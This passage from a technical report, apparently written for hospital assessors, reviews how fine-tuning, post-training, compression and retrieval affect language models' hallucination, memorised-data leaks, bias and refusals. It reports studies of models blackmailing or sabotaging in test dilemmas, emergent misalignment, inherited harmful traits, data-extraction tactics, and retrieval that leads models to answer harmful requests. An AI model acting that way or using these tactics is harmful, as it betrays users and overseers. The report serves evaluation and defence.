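Refusals also protect less well against repeated attempts. Suppose a model completes a memorised address half the time when it complies, but refuses 98% of requests. One attempt then succeeds 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

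1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

An attacker may also find a wording that the model rarely refuses. For open-weight models, a tester should drop the chat template and give the model plain text to continue, since much refusal training uses conversations. Post-training on users' conversations can add private data to the weights.

Other training targets a model's judgement about what to disclose. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and privacy violations. It improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without reducing the models' capabilities. The privacy benchmarks mainly test whether a model shares information in an inappropriate context. This matters when the model's input contains patient records, but the benchmarks do not show whether training text remains in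 the weights.

### How far post-training generalises

A model may score better on a benchmark because it was trained on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this in older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

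But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because the test stops detecting a problem that remains. They got better results from conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on these conversations matched the improvement on the original test with 28 times less data, and the model did better on an audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a final step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, misbehaviour was 19%.

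Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failures mainly to gaps in safety training, since that training consisted mostly of chat conversations without tools. When they added tool descriptions to some of the training, behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tasks did not require them. A hospital should therefore repeat its privacy tests with the assistant's real tools attached, because an assistant that refuses a request in plain chat may not refuse it when it has tools.

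Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the same alignment training could produce different values, depending on which documents about its intended behaviour a model had trained on beforehand. Knowing which post-training methods were used is therefore not enough to predict a model's behaviour. The effects of alignment training remain hard to predict in recent models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

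The strongest evidence that post-training can reduce risk more broadly comes from an experiment at OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model trained with these conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

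Two further experiments make it unlikely that the model had merely learned the subject matter of the tests. A model given the extra training only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Another, whose extra training excluded health and science, still improved on health tests. The reward was also necessary, because when Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked.

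The gains also persisted when a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336.

This is good evidence because it isolates the effect of the reward, but OpenAI ran the experiment on its own models and many of the tests are internal. The fairness training also applied its criteria to one conversation at a time, so it can't replace a paired test.

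### Comparisons to request

An assessor should ask the developer for results from the base and post-trained versions of the model on the same questions. Base models often need a few worked examples in the prompt to produce usable answers, so both versions should get the same examples.

| Risk | Comparison | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable confidence | Accuracy and calibration error, before and after post-training | Accuracy rises, but calibration gets much worse |
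| Guessing | Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, before and after reasoning training | Wrong answers replace abstentions |
| Bias | Explicit questions and paired records, before and after post-training | Stereotyped statements become rare, but decisions still differ between groups |
| Sycophancy | The same questions with a right, wrong or no suggestion from the user | Answers follow the wrong suggestion |
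| Memorised text | Extraction from both versions, with and without the chat template, using equal numbers of attempts | Leaks fall only when the model refuses |
| Narrow training | Tests similar to the training data and tests the developer kept separate | Only the familiar tests improve |

For a closed model, usually only the developer can run the comparisons that need the base version. If the developer declines, the assessor should record the results as withheld and test the post-trained model in the configuration the hospital will use. Those tests can measure the remaining risks, but they can't identify which stage of training caused them.

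## Fine-tuning by later developers

A developer's test results apply to the model it released and may not hold after further training. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to 15 models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, while three medical models from the same family gave unsafe answers to 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%. A hospital that chose the last of these based on the Llama 3.1 8B Instruct results would have greatly underestimated how often it gave unsafe answers.

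A few thousand training examples can be enough to make such changes. Training on that many takes far less than one third of the computing power used to train the original model, which is the threshold at which EU guidance treats whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one.

### New facts and old ones

Organisations often fine-tune a model to teach it new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the facts the model already knows. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model, simple questions such as which country a place is in, and repeated each question 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and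 tested it on known facts they had left out of the training.

During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of the data, accuracy did not fall.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
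|---|---|---|
| Standard, known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Standard, known facts only | None taught | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Self-distillation allowed both. It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

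loss = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student)

The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, saved after one pass through the known facts. The KL term measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of this term. With λ = 1, accuracy on held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak.

Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, lost 11 to 12 points under standard fine-tuning. They lost 18 to 19 points on facts they had known less reliably, which in a hospital might include doses of rarely used drugs. Kaplan and colleagues trained until the models knew nearly all the new facts, and many developers stop sooner. But the effect also appeared with 15,000 ordinary instruction examples that happened to contain some facts. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training and 1.7 points with self-distillation.

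Their explanation is interference. They compare the network to a memory that stores each answer under a key, which is the internal representation of a name. A training step on a new fact changes the score of a possible answer for an old name by

change = η · (answer term) · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, the answer term depends on which answer the step favours, and the last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

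To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from parts of real city names, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points for the city-like names, but by at most 4 points at any scale for the identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1 as the names became less like those of cities. If the model had been running out of capacity, or had learned to guess, the identifiers should have reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

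The formula predicts the order of these results better than their size. In the full account, damage rises with the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared overlap. The average similarity to real cities was 0.71 for city-like names and 0.45 for identifiers, so a million identifiers should have done more harm than 10,000 city-like names, but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative.

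The mix of new and known facts in the training data also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies containing four kinds of fact, such as a person's university. When every training fact of one kind was new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. It fell much less when the data also included known facts of the same kind, and adding a few known facts late in training restored much of the lost accuracy. A hospital that trains a model on new drugs should therefore include facts about drugs the model already knows, and afterwards test it on older drugs with similar names.

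### Facts that a model learns but cannot use

Fine-tuned models often do well on questions that resemble their training data, which can hide how little they have learned. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on a software library's documentation. The model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but these were very similar to the training questions. A further test covered 39 function names from the library in four stages, and only names that passed one stage went on to the next.

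| Stage | Passed, of 23 names that suggest their purpose | Passed, of 16 other names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | 20 | 3 |
| Name the right function for a task | 9 | 0 |
| Pick it out from similar names | 1 | 0 |
| Compare it with a function from other software | 0 | 0 |

The model had apparently guessed most of its descriptions from the names. The experiment used one small, old model and 1,260 question-answer pairs, so newer models may do better. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that Qwen3 models were better at using a new fact in unseen questions if the training examples expressed it in varied ways. Such variation is a drawback for personal data, since paraphrased biographies were easier to extract from a name alone in the Hubble experiments.

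Teaching a model facts can also damage its general behaviour. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small models on short question-answer pairs about engineering or biomedicine. Scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. The score on MMLU, which they measured from the probabilities of the multiple-choice options, fell by less than half a point. The models had learned to write short answers like those in the training data, and their typical response on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) similarly describes models that still recognise facts but fail to recall them in open answers. A multiple-choice medical exam is therefore a poor test of an assistant that writes summaries.

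### Loss of refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when the training data were harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on newer models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, and in 84 of them compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data caused most of the increases. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly caused none, although mathematics raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance by as much as 26 points, so an assessor has to test the actual weights, not just another model made in the same way.

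Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests. Applied unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions, the probes worked as well as before at the end of the user's request. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The information that a request was harmful was still in the network but no longer led reliably to a refusal. Developers may therefore not have to teach the distinction again to repair these models.

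Results in specialised fields vary more. *SafeTune* (2026), a library of tools for testing and repairing fine-tuned models, reports that Llama 3.1 8B's average refusal rate across seven benchmarks fell by 24 percentage points after training on medical data, 28 after legal data and 3 after mathematics. The choice of benchmark mattered as much as the field, since the medical version scored 79.5% on one benchmark and 22.1% on another. In *TRIDENT* (2025), several specialised models, particularly in law and finance, had the lowest safety scores. However, comparing finished models can't show whether they lost their refusals or never had any, as with a medical model built from a base model without refusal training.

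Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, so an assessor can't assume the direction of the change. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave harmful commands to models controlling a simulated hospital robot. Of 14 medical models, seven obeyed fewer such commands than their general counterparts and seven did not. The UltraMedical models were among the safer ones, yet an UltraMedical model produced the 61.2% in the test by Li and colleagues. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, also found mixed results across 100 models, many of which improved on some safety tests and got worse on others.

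### Narrow training and inherited traits

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. When asked a set of unrelated open questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should rule over people. The effect did not appear when the users in the training data asked for flawed code for a security class, so the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code.

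Further training on harmless data may only partly undo such effects. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a narrowly trained model described a picture as an unrelated skydiving scene. After training on harmless data, its answer scored better for safety but was still judgemental and stereotyped. This is only one example, so it can't show how common the problem is.

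Distillation can pass on traits that are not apparent in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies were passed on in the same way, even after filtering. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

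A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's starting weights plus a small change Δ. Their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to the weights. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, and

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about, so a configuration record needs to name the teacher as well as describe the data. Distillation also carries the ordinary risk of training on new facts, because a more knowledgeable teacher's answers will contain facts the student lacks.

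### Memorised fine-tuning data

Models memorise fine-tuning data unusually easily. Developers often make three to five passes through a small dataset, so a model may see an address that appears in four of a patient's notes 20 times. In the Hubble experiments, 16 copies could be enough to expose a biographical detail. Fine-tuning also comes at the end of training, when the Hubble models memorised the most.

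Even a small adapter has enough capacity to store its training data. Porwal and colleagues updated only 1.16% of their model's parameters, or about 80 million. Morris and colleagues estimated that models can store 3.6 bits per parameter, so the updated parameters could hold about 36 megabytes. The 1,260 training pairs probably took up less than one megabyte.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, which makes the problem worse. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* trained chat models on 5,000 real customer-support exchanges about bookings. Strong refusals on a safety test fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits, and the drop was largest when the data still contained personal information. In the earlier example of a memorised address, if fine-tuning cut refusals from 98% to 60%, each attempt would succeed 20% of the time instead of 1%, even though the model would remember no more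 than before.

Differentially private fine-tuning limits memorisation, but small datasets pay the most for it. For a given type of guarantee, the noise in each average update is roughly proportional to

√T / (N · ε)

where T is the number of training steps, N the number of records and ε the privacy limit. With T and ε fixed, a clinic with 5,000 records has to accept 20 times as much noise as a hospital group with 100,000. A guarantee for each patient, who may have many records, needs more noise again. The model may then learn little from the records and, as Ramesh and colleagues found, invent what it failed to learn. For a small clinic, removing patients' identities before training, or keeping the records out of the weights altogether, will often be the better choice.

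### Bias

A model trained on past decisions can learn the prejudice in them, and general safety tests may not reveal it. *SafeTune* describes a credit assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Fine-tuning raised its decision-quality score from 0.34 to 0.52, and it still refused 87.5% of generally harmful requests, down from 91.5%. But on prompts that invited unfair lending, the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero.

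The fair-lending percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts. If the test was that small, refusals fell from two to none, which could easily be chance, and biased answers rose from 16 to 23, which is less likely to be chance. After the developers repaired the model, it refused 97.5% of generally harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning, but 83.3% of its answers on unfair lending were still biased. A good general safety score therefore can't replace a paired test on realistic applications.

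Fine-tuning can also affect safety unequally across languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* tested fine-tuning on harmless data in nine languages and found that compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings. The result depended on both the training language and the test language. A hospital that tests its fine-tuned model only in English could miss that the model has become less safe for Spanish-speaking patients.

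### Merging and compression

Merging can transfer good or bad behaviour without any further training. One repair method in *SafeTune* subtracts a base model's weights from those of a safety-trained version and adds the difference to the damaged model:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + α(θ_safe − θ_base)

The factor α sets the strength of the correction. The correction raised the average refusal rate of a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for law from 52% to 73%, still below the original model's 80%. The rate for a mathematics version rose from 78% to 97%, which may include refusals of legitimate questions. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that merging can also make a model less safe, because common methods pass on a parent's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. A network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights, so an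 assessor cannot predict the merged model's test results by averaging those of its parents.

The effects of compression depend on both the method and the degree. Hong, Duan and colleagues tested older models in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) and found that quantisation to 4 bits largely preserved safety, fairness and privacy scores. Quantisation to 3 bits, or pruning half of the weights, made them noticeably worse.

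Compression can also reverse a privacy repair. Unlearning methods adjust a model's weights so that it no longer reproduces chosen material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that also try to preserve the model's usefulness. The treated models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantisation probably undoes the repair by rounding the weights. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and quantisation rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.4. Any repair that makes only small changes to the weights could fail in the same way, so the assessor should test the compressed model.

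### When fine-tuning lowers risk

The safest kind of fine-tuning changes how a model uses what it knows without teaching it many new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary instruction data, its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with standard training. Accuracy rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and to 86.0% when they changed only the attention layers, and both of these versions also followed instructions better than the original model.

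If a model must learn new facts, the developer can also train it to keep its old behaviour. Shi and colleagues had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions, then penalised the fine-tuned version for departing from those answers. This cut the average drop on five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as with standard training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) similarly preserves the internal patterns behind refusals, and reports a good balance of safety and usefulness after training on medical questions. Training on examples of rightly declining to answer can also help, provided the developer chooses questions that the particular model cannot answer.

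### Checks for a model with a partly unknown history

Suppose a hospital finds a medical model online whose uploader names Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the parent but does not describe the training data. The hospital could check the model in the following order.

1. Compare the weights with those of the named parent. If they are close, the parent's known leaks and weaknesses show what to look for. If not, treat the parent as unknown.
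2. Compress the model, if the hospital plans to, and add the intended system prompt. Run every later test on that configuration.
3. Look for personal data, with and without the chat template, and check whether any details belong to real people. A confirmed leak of patient data rules the model out, so this comes before the more expensive tests. Finding nothing is weak evidence, because the tester doesn't know which records to ask for.
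4. Measure refusals with at least two general benchmarks and a set of requests from the hospital's own work, in every language that patients use.
5. Ask open questions about established drugs, especially those with names similar to newer ones. Count wrong answers and abstentions separately, and compare both with the parent's.
6. Run paired tests on realistic patient records.
7. Read a random sample of answers to open questions that have nothing to do with medicine, since narrow training can cause trouble far from its subject.

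If the model differs sharply from its parent in any of the last four checks, the hospital should ask the uploader what training could explain the difference. Until it gets an answer, the hospital should assume the training data may have included real patient records and limit access to the model to people entitled to see those records.

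## Adding retrieval

A hospital that wants to keep patient records out of a model's weights can use retrieval instead of fine-tuning. Retrieval reduces hallucination on most tests, but it also adds steps that can fail, creates a new route for leaks, and can make a model more likely to answer harmful questions.

### From question to answer

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant whether a patient can take penicillin. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process for finding the relevant records. Indexing software has already split the records into short passages and converted each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Older methods such as BM25 instead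 score passages by the words they share with the question.

The software then joins the pieces into one prompt, and the model produces a response r:

r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

Here G is the model, i the instructions, D the retrieved passages and q the question, and ⊕ means joining text. Each step can fail in a different way.

| Step | Possible error | In the penicillin example |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | The software splits a passage badly or keeps an old version | "Allergies:" ends one passage and "penicillin" begins the next |
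| Permission check | The system searches records the user may not open | The nurse sees a file from another ward |
| Search | The search misses the right passage or prefers a similar one | It returns a note about the mother's allergy |
| Prompt assembly | The software drops a date or source, or buries the key passage | A note from 2015 looks current |
| Generation | The model misreads the passage or adds something from its training | It reports "no known allergies" |
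| Citation | The model cites a real document that doesn't support the answer | The link opens a letter that never mentions penicillin |

Models can overlook a retrieved passage when it is in the middle of a long input. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that run several searches in a row, notes that a false statement at one step can become the basis for the next search.

### The legal research tools

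In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations in a Westlaw research tool "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims in spring 2024 with 202 preregistered legal questions. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct statement without a citation.

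| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often across all questions, but among complete answers, those from Ask Practical Law AI were about twice as likely to contain a hallucination.

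GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The closest comparison is the Westlaw tool, which appeared to run on GPT-4. Its rate was 10 percentage points lower, a gap barely larger than the sampling error. Magesh and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its rate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hallucination persists with retrieval than of how much retrieval reduces it.

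Its most useful result for an assessor is the breakdown of causes. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. An answer can have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
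| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

In one search failure, Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term, for a question about the "moral wrong doctrine". The Westlaw tool more often retrieved a suitable document but misread it. For example, a court had described a company's announcement about digital property, and the tool presented the announcement as the court's own view. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not which passages the model received, so they had to infer some of the causes of these errors.

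They also found that the Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect the software suppressed citations to cases marked as overruled. If so, a lawyer who checked only the cited sources would have missed some of the statements most likely to be false.

The questions were deliberately difficult, and the vendors have changed their products since. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the results for that reason. The rates are out of date, but the distinction between search failures and reading failures still applies.

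### Search on and off

Turning search on and off for the same model is a cleaner test. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) did this in three-question conversations on difficult topics and asked the models to cite sources. An automated judge then opened the sources, including PDFs, to check whether they supported each claim. The table gives the share of claims that were hallucinated or, for coding, the share of responses with an invented package, import or function.

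| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, search off → on | GPT-5.2-thinking, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Each model's rate rose slightly in one subject, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Both developers have since released newer models, so the size of the improvement may have changed.

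On the research questions, search was much better at preventing invented references than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. The share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that the models could not open the PDF files they found, so they often cited papers they could not read in full. A hospital assistant that can search the titles of scanned letters but not their text could fail in the same way.

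Models also repeat mistakes within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers. A tester who asks only single questions will miss these repeated errors.

Models do much better on short factual questions when they can search the web. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right without search.

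Grounding tests measure whether a model's answer is faithful to documents in its input. On Google's FACTS benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% for grounding, GPT-5 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Opus scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on questions it could research online. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of search.

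*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gave five small open-weight models the same 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE, another benchmark, with different sets of documents. The models got 4–10% right without documents and 82–92% right with a document that contained the answer. Accuracy was only 20–33% when the input mixed useful documents with distracting ones. The mixed sets included a limited amount of text containing the answer, so missing evidence may explain part of the drop. Even so, retrieving more documents will not necessarily make an assistant more accurate.

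### Harmful answers from safe documents

Developers usually train and test refusals on questions without documents attached. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, gave eleven models 5,592 harmful questions with and without retrieval from English Wikipedia. For retrieval, they used BM25 to fetch five paragraphs per question and told the models to use only those. An automated judge, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval.

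Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Wikipedia does contain some dangerous material, such as descriptions of famous malware, so the search might simply have found it. To check, An and colleagues had two models judge the retrieved paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both judges flagged at least one paragraph in it. By this measure, 94.7% of the sets were safe, and the model gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions that came with them. For the 5.3% of sets that were unsafe, the figure was 31.5%. Together these give

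0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315 = 0.075 + 0.017 = 0.092

About 82% of the unsafe answers (0.075 of 0.092) followed safe documents. Each unsafe document was more likely to lead to an unsafe answer, but there were too few of them to explain the increase.

The judges may have missed some dangerous paragraphs, but probably not enough to explain all the unsafe answers. If all the unsafe answers came from sets with harmful material, and each such set produced an unsafe answer 31.5% of the time, about 29% of the sets would have to contain harmful material. That is more than five times the share the judges flagged. An error that large is unlikely, because An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found the two-judge method effective.

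The answers suggested two explanations. Models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. They also added knowledge from their training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources differs too much from the examples in safety training to trigger a refusal. Even one retrieved document could change a model's behaviour considerably.

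| Model | Unsafe answers without retrieval | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B were equally safe without documents but differed greatly in safety with them. Gemma's low figures are misleading because it looked safe partly by being bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved documents, it refused 22.2% of the time and got only 42.5% right.

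Attacks may not carry over from the plain model either. When An and colleagues optimised jailbreak prompts (wording designed to defeat refusals) against Llama 3 8B without retrieval, most of them failed once retrieval was on. A hospital therefore can't use jailbreak results for the plain model to estimate how vulnerable its assistant is.

### Separating the topic from the answer

An and colleagues let the search engine choose the documents, so they could not control whether a document contained the answer to a harmful question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves. They tested five newer models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents including one with the answer, documents on the topic but without the answer, and random harmless documents. The table shows how often the models answered the harmful questions accurately.

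| Model | No documents | Answer included | On topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three automated judges separately classified each response as harmful or not, and the majority verdict was used. All five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer, and least often when the documents were random. Input length alone therefore does not explain the loss of safety.

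On-topic documents had mixed effects. Harmful responses from Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly the level without documents or fell below it. Phi's rose slightly but remained rare, while Qwen's rose clearly. Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it noted that they lacked the information, then listed steps anyway. For some models only, these results support An and colleagues' finding that harmless documents can lead a model to reveal harmful knowledge.

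Qwen's results also show why a test without documents is a poor basis for choosing a model. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer. Phi was the safest in both cases.

The good results with random documents are partly due to missing information. In many of the refusals, the reason given was that the documents did not contain the answer, with no objection to the request itself. Such a model might comply once the search finds a better document, so a tester should record the reason given for each refusal.

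The harm rates depend on the choice of judge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, was 0.56 across the three judges and the separate check of accuracy. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses about fraud, compared with 14.8% for LlamaGuard and 16.2% for WildGuard, but it was the strictest of the three on chemical weapons. The broad differences between conditions were similar for all three judges, so they are more reliable than any single rate.

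The experiment is also limited to one run, in English, on small open-weight models without system prompts or filters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms. With 346 questions, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. The experiment did not cover privacy or specialised advice, including medical advice, so a hospital needs its own questions on both.

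### Document permissions

If an assistant searches a document store using an account that can open every file, it can leak a patient's record to an employee who is allowed to open only some of the files.

The safest time to check permissions is before the search. The software looks up which records the employee may open and searches only those, so no forbidden passage reaches the model. Instructing the model in the system prompt not to reveal passages from other patients' records is much less safe, because those passages are already in its input and it may quote them anyway.

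Filtering search results keeps forbidden passages out of the model's input but can make answers worse. If the search returns five passages and the employee may open only one, the model doesn't receive the permitted passages that ranked sixth or lower. A notice that the system has hidden four results could itself reveal that a patient attends a particular clinic.

The same permissions have to cover every copy of a record. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that vectors can reveal information about the original text and that stored memories can pass from one user to another. For example, an assistant might save a summary during a doctor's session and reuse it when a receptionist asks about the same patient. Permissions can also go out of date. If the search index copies the access rules only at midnight, an employee who stops working on a ward in the morning can still search its records until midnight.

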